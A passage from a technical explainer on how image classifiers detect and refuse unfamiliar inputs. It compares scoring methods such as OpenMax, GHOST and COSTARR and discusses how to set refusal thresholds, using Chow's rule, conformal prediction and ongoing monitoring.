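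The fourth step lowers the logits of the $\alpha$ highest-ranked classes. It multiplies the logit at rank $i$ by

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F(d_i)$$

so the leading class takes the largest reduction. (The formula in the original algorithm has $1 - F$ where this one has $F$, which would penalise typical inputs instead of distant ones; the accompanying explanation describes the version here.) With $\alpha = 3$, the factor for dog is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.89 = 0.40$, and its logit falls from 4 to 1.61. The other two logits are zero and stay there.

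The last step uses the amount removed, 2.39, as the logit for "unknown" and applies softmax to all four logits. The exponentials are 10.9 for unknown, 5.0 for dog and 1 each for cat and bird, so the probabilities are 0.61, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.06. Unknown has the highest probability, so OpenMax classifies the raccoon as unknown.

A fox with logits (7, 5, 2) would be accepted because it lies only 1.41 from the dog mean, and $F$ is zero at that distance. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this weakness for closely related classes, such as another species of shark, so they also refuse inputs whose highest probability is low.

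OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early deep network, with 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did particularly well on fooling images, which made up half of the inputs it should have refused, so the gain on ordinary photographs of unknown classes was probably smaller.

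Later results are consistent with that interpretation. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested a variant that compares the directions of feature vectors on three ImageNet tests of increasing difficulty. Its AUROC was 98.7%, 83.4% and 86.4%, against 95.3%, 80.1% and 86.4% for softmax, so it had no advantage on the hardest test. Using the largest logit as the score worked better than OpenMax on the two harder tests. OpenMax's curve is also fitted to very few examples. One mislabelled picture among the 20 most distant "dogs" can stretch the curve and make the network accept more raccoons as dogs.

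### Training an "unknown" output or reciprocal points

A more direct approach is to add a fourth output, "unknown", and train it on sample unknowns such as foxes, horses and empty rooms. A classifier with $K$ known classes then has $K+1$ outputs. Van den Bergh and colleagues use the largest known-class probability as the familiarity score, since a high probability for "unknown" already lowers the others.

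The new output may learn to recognise foxes and horses instead of unfamiliarity. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods, including an "unknown" output, OpenMax and a softmax threshold, on the same three ImageNet tests. Most did well at refusing classes used as sample unknowns in training, but they tended to do poorly on classes they had never seen, especially in the harder tests.

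Reciprocal points need no sample unknowns. A prototype for "dog" represents what dogs look like, whereas a reciprocal point $p_c$ represents everything that is not class $c$. The network computes the logit from the distance to that point, where $D$ is the number of features:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{D}\lVert \varphi - p_c \rVert^2 - \varphi^\top p_c$$

With two features and a reciprocal point for dog at (−1, 0), an image at (3, 0) gets a dog logit of $16/2 + 3 = 11$, while an image at (0, 0) gets 0.5. Training pushes each class away from its reciprocal point, and a penalty limits how far it can go. The known classes should then end up around the edge of a bounded region, with unfamiliar inputs near the middle and low logits for every class. But nothing in training places a raccoon in the middle, so it lands among the cats if it shares enough features with them.

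The best-known version is ARPL. ARPL+CS, the variant used in the cross-field tests described earlier, adds artificial "confusing samples" that the network learns to place equally far from all the reciprocal points.

### Better classifiers refuse better

Until 2021, papers on open-set recognition usually reported large gains over a softmax threshold. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that this baseline was undertrained. They found a correlation of 0.95 between networks' accuracy on known classes and their AUROC for detecting new ones, across five standard tests and three training methods.

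They then trained the ordinary classifier longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and slightly softened target labels. In the hardest of the standard tests, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the softmax threshold rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. Switching to the largest logit added only 0.3 points there, but 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The improved training also raised ARPL+CS from its earlier 78.2% to 82.5% on TinyImageNet, and its average over all six tests was within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's. Much of the improvement that earlier papers credited to special open-set methods could therefore have come from better training.

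Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The standard training loss encourages calibration, so a classifier that generalises better should also have more trustworthy low probabilities. This explains why a dog that is hard to classify should get a low probability, but not why a raccoon should, since calibration concerns inputs from the known classes.

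On ImageNet, the correlation was weaker across different kinds of network, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99. The similarity of the unknown classes affected AUROC more than their number did. Switching from dissimilar to similar classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while testing with 10,000 new classes instead of 1,000 lowered it by about 0.6.

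Later work supports the link, but not in every case. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a similar relation among classifiers that match images to text, but no clear relation among object detectors, which also locate objects in a picture. The most accurate detector was the worst at handling unknown objects. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a comparison of 56 versions of one ImageNet network in which detection of unfamiliar inputs first improved with accuracy, then declined slightly for training recipes that raised accuracy by blending training images.

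Every score seems to perform worse when the classifier is weak. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested scores on recordings of brain activity, using a network that labelled only 55% to 74% of known seizures correctly. Energy reached an AUROC of 64.2% and softmax 55.1%. But a strong classifier does not guarantee that a score will work well, as Chen, Xiao and Fang's aircraft test showed.

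### GHOST and COSTARR

Two methods from 2025 show that changing the score on a trained network can make a considerable difference, so accuracy is not all that matters.

GHOST records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every feature for every class, using correctly classified training images. For a new input with predicted class $k$, it adds up the deviations from that class and divides the winning logit by the total:

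$$s = \sum_d \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}} \qquad \gamma = \frac{z_k}{s}$$

A low $\gamma$ means the input is unfamiliar. Suppose dogs average 10 and 2 on two features, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A dog at (11.5, 2.25) is 0.5 standard deviations from the average on each feature, so $s = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. A raccoon at (7, 4) is 1 and 4 standard deviations away, so $s = 1 + 4 = 5$. If both have a dog logit of 8, their largest logits don't distinguish them, but dividing by $s$ gives $\gamma = 8$ for the dog and $\gamma = 1.6$ for the raccoon. Unlike the usual Mahalanobis score, GHOST uses separate standard deviations for each class, but it ignores correlations between features.

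Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on two large networks trained on ImageNet. On the transformer, with photographs from a public image collection as the unfamiliar inputs, GHOST had an AUROC of 95%, compared with 87% for softmax and 82% for the largest logit. Its FPR95 was 26%, compared with 52% for softmax and 49% for the largest logit. On new ImageNet classes similar to the known ones, its AUROC was lower, at 81%, compared with 75% for softmax and 71% for the largest logit.

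GHOST also spread its mistakes more evenly across the known classes. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of the unfamiliar photographs were wrongly accepted, then computed the share of each known class that was both accepted and labelled correctly. The standard deviation of these shares, divided by their mean, was 0.17 for GHOST, 0.38 for softmax and 0.52 for the largest logit. With a poor score, most of the wrongly refused photographs come from a few difficult classes, and the overall AUROC does not show this.

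GHOST assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class. A statistical test rejected this for 2.8% of the feature-class pairs in the transformer. The paper describes that as the expected rate of false alarms, but its correction for multiple testing should make even one false alarm unlikely, so about 36,000 of the 1.28 million pairs probably don't follow a bell curve. GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older network for which the test rejected 8.3% of pairs. It also scored slightly below softmax, 82.7% to 83.2%, with one convolutional network tested on photographs of places.

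*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attenuation hypothesis, which is that information showing an input is unfamiliar can be present in the features but hardly reach the logits. For example, a "black mask" feature is no use for recognising cats, so the network gives it a weight near zero for that class. If a raccoon activates the feature at 9 and the weight is 0.02, the feature changes the cat logit by only 0.18.

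Their score therefore uses the features twice. It joins the list of raw features to a list of the same features multiplied by the predicted class's weights. It then compares the direction of the combined list with the average for that class, and multiplies this similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They keep the raw logit because softmax would remove the information carried by its size. For example, smaller objects often have smaller logits.

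The main tests fixed a threshold on one set of images and measured the share of correct decisions on others. PostMax, the previous leader in this kind of test, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. With ResNet-50 and NINCO, COSTARR scored 69.3%, softmax 67.5% and PostMax 62.3%. With the transformer, COSTARR scored 78.0%, softmax 73.7% and PostMax 74.9%. With a recent convolutional network, COSTARR led PostMax by only 0.1 points.

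Removing parts of the score gives mixed support to the hypothesis. The comparison used AUOSCR, the area under a curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted and labelled correctly against the share of unknowns accepted, so it cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. With the newest transformer on NINCO, raw features alone scored 0.809, weighted features alone 0.807, and the full method 0.812. The gaps were much larger on ResNet-50, where raw features scored 0.681, weighted features 0.365, and the full method 0.699. However, the reduced versions also chose the class without using the logits, so part of their loss may come from mislabelling known inputs rather than from failing to detect unknowns.

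COSTARR's main comparisons leave out GHOST. With the same transformer on NINCO, the COSTARR paper reports an AUOSCR of 0.80 for its method, and the GHOST paper reports 0.81 for its own. But their values for plain softmax also differ (0.755 and 0.78, respectively), so the papers' set-ups differ and these figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also moved Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet tests out of their main results because an earlier check had found more than 40% overlap between the supposedly new classes and the known ones. This overlap may have lowered GHOST's scores on those tests, and it makes the ImageNet correlations between accuracy and refusal less certain.

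### Magnitude collapse

Several of these scores depend on the length, or magnitude, of the feature vector, which is often shorter for unfamiliar images, although PostMax's inventors observed the opposite. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that scores sensitive to magnitude did consistently well in its large tests.

Some training methods widen the difference in feature length between known and unknown inputs. Outlier Exposure does so indirectly, since the network can produce even probabilities for sample unknowns by shrinking their features towards zero, which makes all the logits equal. Objectosphere adds an explicit penalty of $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ for sample unknowns and $\max(0, \xi - \lVert\varphi\rVert^2)$ for known inputs, where $\xi$ is the squared length below which known inputs are penalised.

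Van den Bergh and colleagues found that training a network to shrink the features of sample unknowns goes wrong when those unknowns resemble known classes. If the unknowns include foxes, for example, the network also shrinks the features of fox-like dogs, which then look unfamiliar. The researchers call this magnitude collapse. No score applied afterward can separate these dogs from the foxes, because their features now overlap.

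The experiments combined five training methods with five scores for unfamiliarity. In the small tests, networks learned four classes from CIFAR-10 and had to refuse classes from CIFAR-100. With 50 sample unknown classes and a softmax score, Outlier Exposure raised AUOSCR from 90.4% to 96.2%, and an extra "unknown" output raised it to 96.3%.

The large tests use ImageNet classes. In the easiest, every dog breed is a known class. In the second, some hunting dogs are known classes and others are sample unknowns. The third divides several groups of objects among known classes, sample unknowns and true unknowns. These are the AUOSCR values for the third test:

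| Training | Softmax score | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no sample unknowns | 78.1% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Objectosphere | 78.1% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Extra "unknown" output | 77.8% | 79.7% | 79.6% |

The benefit of sample unknowns almost disappears. PostMax relies on magnitude, and it makes the two methods that change magnitude worse. The extra output still helps by only 0.8 points, and the paper doesn't report how much ImageNet results vary between runs.

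A network with an extra "unknown" output avoids most of the collapse because it must also classify foxes with high confidence. To guarantee a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ with $C$ outputs, the winning logit must exceed the next by $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \log(C-1)$. For the four outputs dog, cat, bird and unknown, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gap is 5.7. If each unit of feature length adds 0.5 to the gap, the feature vector needs a length of at least 11.4. The training loss therefore pushes the features of foxes outwards in their own direction, whereas Outlier Exposure would pull them towards zero.

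The researchers reproduced the collapse with handwriting. They used digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as the sample unknowns, including "i" and "l", which look like a 1. A network trained normally accepted and correctly labelled 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the score. The range was 66% to 87% with Outlier Exposure and 58% to 89% with Objectosphere, while under both methods the digits with no similar letters stayed above 96%. The extra output also accepted and correctly labelled fewer 1s under some scores, with a range of 67% to 95%.

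The extra output is also not the best choice by every measure. In the third test, it had the lowest share of correct decisions when used with a softmax score and a threshold fixed in advance, at 70.7% against 78.2% for ordinary training. In the second test, reciprocal points with GHOST reached 80.5%, ahead of every combination with the extra output. A shelter with photographs of foxes can reasonably train an "unknown" output on them, but should then use a score such as PostMax or GHOST and check whether the network has started to answer "unknown" for dogs that look like foxes.

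### Matching the score to the network

To find a pattern behind these changing rankings, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a vision transformer pretrained on other data. They trained each network on one of four collections of small images. The unfamiliar images came from other collections, which they grouped as near, middle or far by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's features. They identified a group of leading scores that a statistical test couldn't separate, rather than a single best score.

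For catching mistakes on known classes, softmax-based scores did best on both networks. For unfamiliar images, the leaders depended on both the network and the distance:

| Unfamiliar images | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Energy, and comparisons with class averages or boundaries | Reconstruction error |
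| Far | Comparisons with class averages, boundaries or stored examples | Reconstruction-type scores and pNML, a score based on the outputs |

They relate this to neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained classifiers to pack each class tightly around its average and align the last layer's weights with those averages. The convolutional networks showed it strongly. When a class such as dogs forms a tight cluster, an image's distance from it is informative. The transformers showed much less neural collapse, so their classes were looser and the leftover part of a reconstruction was more useful.

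They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without using any unfamiliar images. When the predictor was trained on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, its shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the best single score did. This comparison favors the shortlist, because it counts only the best of the shortlist's roughly eight scores. The predicted shortlist also beat random shortlists of the same size, but by a smaller margin. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, it was about as good as a random shortlist.

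Even their "near" images come from separate collections, such as photographs of places, so the results may not carry over to a new animal photographed by the same camera. The held-out ImageNet classes are a better guide to that case, and the scores differed little on them. In the hardest test by van den Bergh and colleagues, all five scores on an ordinarily trained network had an AUROC between 86.4% and 88.7%.

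### What a score can reveal about a refusal

When several scores perform about equally, a designer can choose the one that is easiest to explain. Researchers built these scores to rank inputs, so any explanation is a by-product. A nearest-neighbour score can show a user the images most similar to the input, but not why they weren't similar enough. GHOST can list the features that deviated most, but "feature 412 was eight standard deviations too high" means little until someone works out what feature 412 responds to.

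| Score | Training data needed at run time | Retraining | Sample unknowns | What it can tell a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | None | No | No | Which known classes were nearly tied |
| Largest logit, energy | None | No | No | That the evidence for every class was weak |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and shared spread | No | No | The nearest class and the features that differed from it |
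| Nearest neighbour | Stored features of training examples | No | No | The most similar training pictures |
| Reconstruction error | Average and main directions, or a trained decoder | Only for a decoder | No | Which features or image regions the reconstruction missed |
| OpenMax | Class averages and Weibull curves | No | Some, to tune its settings | How extreme the distance was compared with the class's own outliers |
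| GHOST | Average and spread of each feature per class | No | No | Which features were unusual for the predicted class |
| COSTARR | Class averages of raw and weighted features, range of logits | No | No | Whether the unusual features were ones the class ignores |
| Extra "unknown" output | None | Yes | Yes | That the input resembled the sample unknowns |
| Reciprocal points | None beyond the learned points | Yes | No | That the input was not far enough from "not dog", "not cat" and "not bird" |

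## Setting the threshold for refusal

Each input gets a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and the network refuses to answer when the score is above a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs kept out of training score at or below it. With 1,000 such photographs of dogs, cats and birds, the shelter would sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 950th as its threshold. This method requires no unfamiliar photographs.

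Benchmarks usually use 95%, but a shelter or a hospital may need a different figure. Papers also differ on whether the 95% refers to known or unknown inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the usual definition of FPR95, in which the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs it flags. An error rate of 10% therefore means that the system accepts 10% of unknown inputs in the first paper, but refuses 10% of known inputs in the second.

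### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs overall can have very different acceptance rates for individual classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using the largest logit as the score. Acceptance rates ranged from 91.2% to 97.5% across the ten classes for a CIFAR-10 network, and from 72.9% to 100% for an ImageNet network.

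Unequal refusal rates also make the overall rate depend on the mix of classes. Suppose the shelter's threshold refuses 2% of dogs and 20% of birds. If one animal in ten is a bird and the rest are dogs, the system refuses 3.8% of all animals. If a storm brings in enough birds to make up half the animals, it refuses 11%, although nothing about the dogs, the birds or the camera has changed. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could flood the system with images of a class it often refuses and hide the real unknowns among the false alarms.

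Their remedy is a separate 95% threshold for each class. If the network's best guess is "cat", the system applies the cat threshold. On CIFAR-10, this brought every class to between 94.9% and 95.0%. With 1,000 fresh images per class, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.7 points, so the thresholds were probably fitted to the same images used to test them. Results would be less exact in real use, especially for rare classes, because with 20 photographs of a class, the 95% point depends on one or two of them.

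Separate thresholds can also make a network accept more unknown images, because they are looser for the classes with the weakest scores. The share of unknown images accepted rose from 57% to 65% on ImageNet and from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10, but fell from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. Whether separate thresholds are worthwhile depends on how important it is to accept known images from different classes, such as birds and dogs, at the same rate.

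### How common the unknowns are

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how many unknown inputs the system will meet, but the usefulness of its refusals does. Take a detector that refuses 5% of known inputs and accepts 12.9% of unknown ones, which are the rates that *PIP-Net* (2023) reports for a network trained on cats and dogs and tested on birds. Here is what it does with 10,000 inputs:

| | 1% unknown | 50% unknown |
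|---|---|---|
| Known inputs refused | 495 | 250 |
| Unknown inputs refused | 87 | 4,355 |
| Share of refusals that are unknown | 15% | 95% |
| Unknown inputs accepted | 13 | 645 |
| Share of accepted inputs that are unknown | 0.1% | 12% |

When unknowns are rare, a person who reviews the refusals finds a known animal about six times in seven. Some of those refusals are still useful, because the classifier would have mislabelled the animal. But a reviewer who keeps seeing ordinary dogs may stop looking carefully. When unknowns are common, nearly all the refusals are correct, and the problem becomes the unknowns that the classifier accepts.

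A stricter standard for refusing would help in the first case, but it would also catch fewer unknown inputs. If unknowns make up 1% of inputs, then for half the refusals to be unknown, the detector would have to refuse only 0.9% of known inputs while still catching 87% of unknown ones. Moving the threshold to refuse so few known inputs would lower that 87%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) recommends measures based on precision (the share of refused inputs that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown inputs that are refused) when unknown inputs are rare.

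The same effect appears in network security. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested a small network that labels internet traffic as normal or as a type of attack, placed behind a conventional fixed-rule filter. An estimated 55% of the alarms were correct on a day when attacks made up 0.5% of the traffic, compared with 99.8% on a day when they made up 41%. The system caught at least 97% of the attacks on both days. The kinds of attack also differed between the days, which may explain part of the gap.

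### Chow's rule

A builder who can put a price on mistakes doesn't need the 95% convention. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a refusal costs $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Refusing is cheaper when

$$1 - p_{\max} > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only when its largest class probability is above $1 - c$, where $c$ is the loss from a refusal as a fraction of the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, which sets the threshold at 0.8. This threshold is right for the shelter if a wrong label wastes ten minutes of staff time and a refusal wastes two. With three classes, the largest probability is always at least one third, so refusing is never worthwhile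 when $c$ is above two thirds.

The simple rule assumes that all errors carry the same penalty. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for dog, 0.40 for cat and 0.05 for bird, and the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.5 for a refusal. The rule answers "dog". But if mislabelling a cat carries a penalty of 3, because the cat would go into a pen with dogs, the expected penalty is $0.40 \times 3 + 0.05 = 1.25$ for answering "dog" and 0.60 for answering "cat", so refusing is best. Santillana uses the same probabilities to make this point, and finds that a threefold penalty for missed attacks changed the best decision for 13% of the inputs in one validation set.

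Chow's rule also needs a well-calibrated classifier, because the calculation takes the probabilities at face value.

### Why Chow's rule misses unknown classes

The probabilities in Chow's rule describe how likely each class is if the input belongs to a known class. They leave out the chance that it doesn't. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when both kinds of error matter. The system should refuse an input $x$ when

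$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - p_{\max}) + c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the weight on refusing a known input, $c_{out}$ is the weight on accepting an unknown one, and the remaining weight is on mislabelling. The ratio compares how common such an input is among unknown inputs with how common it is among known ones. With $c_{out} = 0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

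Suppose $c_{in} = 0.1$ and $c_{out} = 0.3$, and a classifier assigns a raccoon image a cat probability of 0.96. The ambiguity term is $0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.024$, which is below 0.1, so Chow's rule would accept the image. If such images are five times as common among unknown inputs as among cats, dogs and birds, the second term adds $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ and the system refuses.

No threshold on $p_{\max}$ can replace the missing term. Suppose one photograph has a 30% chance each of being a dog, a cat or a bird and a 10% chance of being a raccoon. A second has a 5% chance of being each of the first three and an 85% chance of being a raccoon. A perfect classifier of the three known classes gives every class a probability of one third for both photographs, so any threshold either accepts both or refuses both. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the largest logit can also fail, because it too contains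 no information about the unknown inputs.

The best threshold also depends on how common unknowns are. If accepting an unknown animal is ten times as bad as refusing a known one, and we ignore mislabelling, the system should refuse whenever the odds that the animal is unknown are above 1 to 10. To get these odds, we multiply the odds before seeing the image by the ratio in the formula. The ratio must therefore be above 9.9 if 1% of animals are unknown, but only above 0.1 if half are.

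In practice nobody knows $P_{out}$. Narasimhan and colleagues either put an ordinary unfamiliarity score in its place or estimate the ratio from a sample that mixes known and unknown inputs. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, instead train the network to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and then combine the answers:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

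The extra 1 in the denominator gives "none of these" a share of the probability. The logits (2, 0, −1) from the earlier softmax example give "unknown" a probability of 0.10, and (−8, −10, −11) give it 0.9996, although softmax assigns both images the same class probabilities. These values depend on how the network was trained, because ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The training uses no unknown inputs, so the probability of "unknown" doesn't reflect how often such inputs will appear in use.

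### Mixed-prior decision risk

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) does not deal with this last problem, although its title may suggest that it does. Its "mixed prior" combines the discrete known classes with a continuous range of possible unknown ones. It does not include a range of guesses about how common unknowns are, and in every test the model assumes that half of all inputs are unknown.

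The method also leaves the threshold unchanged. It estimates the risk that each decision is wrong, so a person can check the riskiest ones. Suppose the system accepts an animal as a cat, and the model's probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.2 for unknown. The risk is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. If the system had refused to classify the animal, the risk would be the total probability of the known classes, $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$.

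This calculation can fail on a badly blurred photograph of a dog. The image's features lie far from every known class, so the model is almost certain that it is unknown, and refusing appears to carry little risk. Because the unknowns form a continuous range, the method can also check how much of that range is compatible with the image. A sharp photograph of a raccoon is compatible with only a narrow part, whereas the blurred dog is compatible with nearly all of it. The method adds a penalty for refusing images like the blurred dog, then uses errors on a validation set to weight the penalty and the three error risks (accepted unknowns, confused classes and refused knowns).

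In face recognition tests with a threshold that accepted 20% of unknown faces, the method scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of errors and 0 is a random one. The group's earlier method, HolUE, scored 0.73. Nearly all the gain came from tuning the weights. Equal weights scored 0.31, and tuned weights without the penalty for vague refusals scored 0.90. Across nine datasets of images, sound and text, the method improved on HolUE by a statistically clear margin on five, and HolUE was clearly better on one, a set of questions from Yahoo Answers.

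The assumed share of unknowns matters most if someone reads the risks as probabilities. If unknowns were 1% of the stream, an input that the model scores as equally likely to be known or unknown would have only a 1% chance of being unknown. Changing the share multiplies every input's odds of being unknown by the same factor. The inputs therefore keep their order, but a threshold such as "check everything above 0.3" would select quite different ones. A builder who is unsure of the share can repeat the calculation for several plausible values and see which decisions change.

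### Conformal refusal

The 95% convention promises nothing exact about new inputs, because the validation photographs are only a sample. Conformal prediction supplies a guarantee with a small correction. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the recipe: compute the scores of $N$ known inputs that played no part in training, sort them, and use as the threshold the one at position

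$$\lceil (1 - \alpha)(N + 1) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable chance of refusing a known input and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 photographs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 190th lowest score.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) gives a short proof. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. With fewer than 19 old photographs, the threshold's position would be beyond the end of the list, and no threshold taken from their scores could give this guarantee.

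The argument works for any score and any network, but it requires the photographs to be exchangeable. *Classification with Reject Option* defines this to mean that their distribution does not depend on their order. Photographs drawn at random from one stable source meet this requirement. If the 199 were taken in summer and the new one in winter, the new one may be more likely to rank high, and the proof fails.

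Even with exchangeable data, the 95% is an average over possible sets of 199 photographs, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it need not hold for the particular set a builder has. With 199 photographs, there is about a 46% chance that the threshold will refuse more than 5% of known inputs in the long run. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a more cautious threshold. To keep that chance below 10%, the shelter would use the 194th lowest score, which refuses 3% of known animals on average but also accepts more unknown ones. With 10,000 photographs, the correction hardly matters, and conformal refusal is almost the same as the ordinary convention.

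The guarantee does not limit the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. A random score would satisfy it while refusing 5% of dogs and 5% of raccoons. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that how well the system flags outliers depends on the score. It also interprets refusal as a statistical test, in which the system refuses an input if its score would be too rare for an input exchangeable with the calibration data.

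In its more familiar form, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This guarantee does not hold for a raccoon when the only labels are dog, cat and bird, because no set of them contains the right label. *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) adapts the method into a refusal rule. For each possible label, the system subtracts that label's probability from the highest probability of any other label. Comparing the result with those of the calibration examples gives a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration examples that fit their own labels no better. The largest p-value is the credibility of the answer, and the system refuses when it is too low.

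This version starts from class probabilities, so it has the same weakness they do. The raccoon in the OpenMax example had a dog probability of 0.96, which gives it a value of −0.95 for "dog". The average dog in that example has a value of −0.96, so the raccoon is nearly as credible a dog as the average dog.

Santillana tested how conformal sets perform as data age, using a detector that labels computer files as harmless or malicious. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Over twelve later weeks, they contained it for 89.5% to 93.5% of files, so gradual change in the data did little harm. For malicious files from a separate challenge collection, almost all from unknown families, the sets contained the right label 27% of the time.

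### A threshold that did not transfer

A threshold copied from one system to another can fail completely. Santillana trained VX-One networks on two collections of internet traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. Each network was meant to abstain on the missing family by refusing to answer whenever its largest probability fell below 0.5. By Chow's rule, this threshold means that a refusal is considered half as bad as an error.

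On UNSW, the networks abstained on an average of 37.5% of inputs from the missing family, ranging from 3% to 92% by family. On CIC, they abstained on almost none. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased the rates to 97.3% on UNSW and 17.8% on CIC. These figures cover only the missing families, and a threshold this strict would probably also refuse many known inputs.

The CIC networks were so confident that in five of the seven tests, at least half the inputs from the missing family had a largest probability of 0.999 or more. The networks mostly labelled these attacks as normal traffic. Setting the threshold at the 95% point of each network's scores would avoid reusing one threshold across networks with different levels of confidence, but it couldn't separate known from unknown inputs when the scores of both are close to 1. The networks' separate output for "attack or not" did better on most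 CIC families, with an AUROC of 0.97 for password-guessing attacks but only 0.43 for port scans.

Time can have the same effect as a change of dataset. When Santillana split CIC by day instead of at random, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from at most about 0.04 to about 0.40. A Chow threshold is meaningless when the probabilities are that far off. *OOD-RL-Bench* also found that a detector may separate normal from anomalous inputs well but still be slow to cross its preset alarm threshold.

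### Monitoring and resetting a threshold

The simplest warning sign is a change in the refusal rate, but it can have several causes. The detector in the table refuses 5.8% of inputs when 1% are unknown. A rise to 9.1% could mean that 5% are now unknown, or that a dirty lens has raised the refusal rate for known animals from 5% to 8.3%. These problems need different repairs, so somebody has to look at a sample of the refusals. Tracking the rate for each predicted class also helps, since a sudden rise among "cats" suggests either a new animal that resembles them or a problem with photographs of cats.

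Reviewing refusals won't reveal the unknown inputs that the system accepts. When 1% of inputs are unknown, only about one accepted input in 730 is unknown, so a random check of 200 accepted inputs would usually find none. Checking the accepted inputs closest to the threshold is likely to find more, but it will miss a raccoon that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

One can test for change without class labels by training a second classifier to tell recent inputs from the calibration inputs. If it does better than chance on fresh examples of both, the two groups differ, and the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds. For example, an error rate of 40% on equal numbers of each shows that the distributions differ by at least $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Santillana stresses that the groups may still differ if the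 second classifier does no better than chance, because they may differ in a way that it couldn't learn.

To reset the threshold, the builder collects recent inputs, has a person confirm that they belong to known classes, and finds the 95% point again. Skipping the confirmation is risky. If 100 of 1,000 recent photographs show raccoons and these have the highest scores, the new threshold will accept half of the raccoon photographs.

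A new threshold helps only if the score still ranks unknown inputs above known ones. On the second day of Santillana's by-day test, port scans arrived, a family absent from training, and the attack detector's AUROC was 0.56. Refitting its probabilities with labels from the day before reduced their mean squared error only from 0.539 to 0.504, while answering 50% for every input would give an error of 0.25. Further training on the old data plus the previous day's raised AUROC to 0.80 after one pass and 0.84 after two, but it fell to 0.76 after four. The probabilities stayed as unreliable as before, so the improved detector would still have needed a new threshold.

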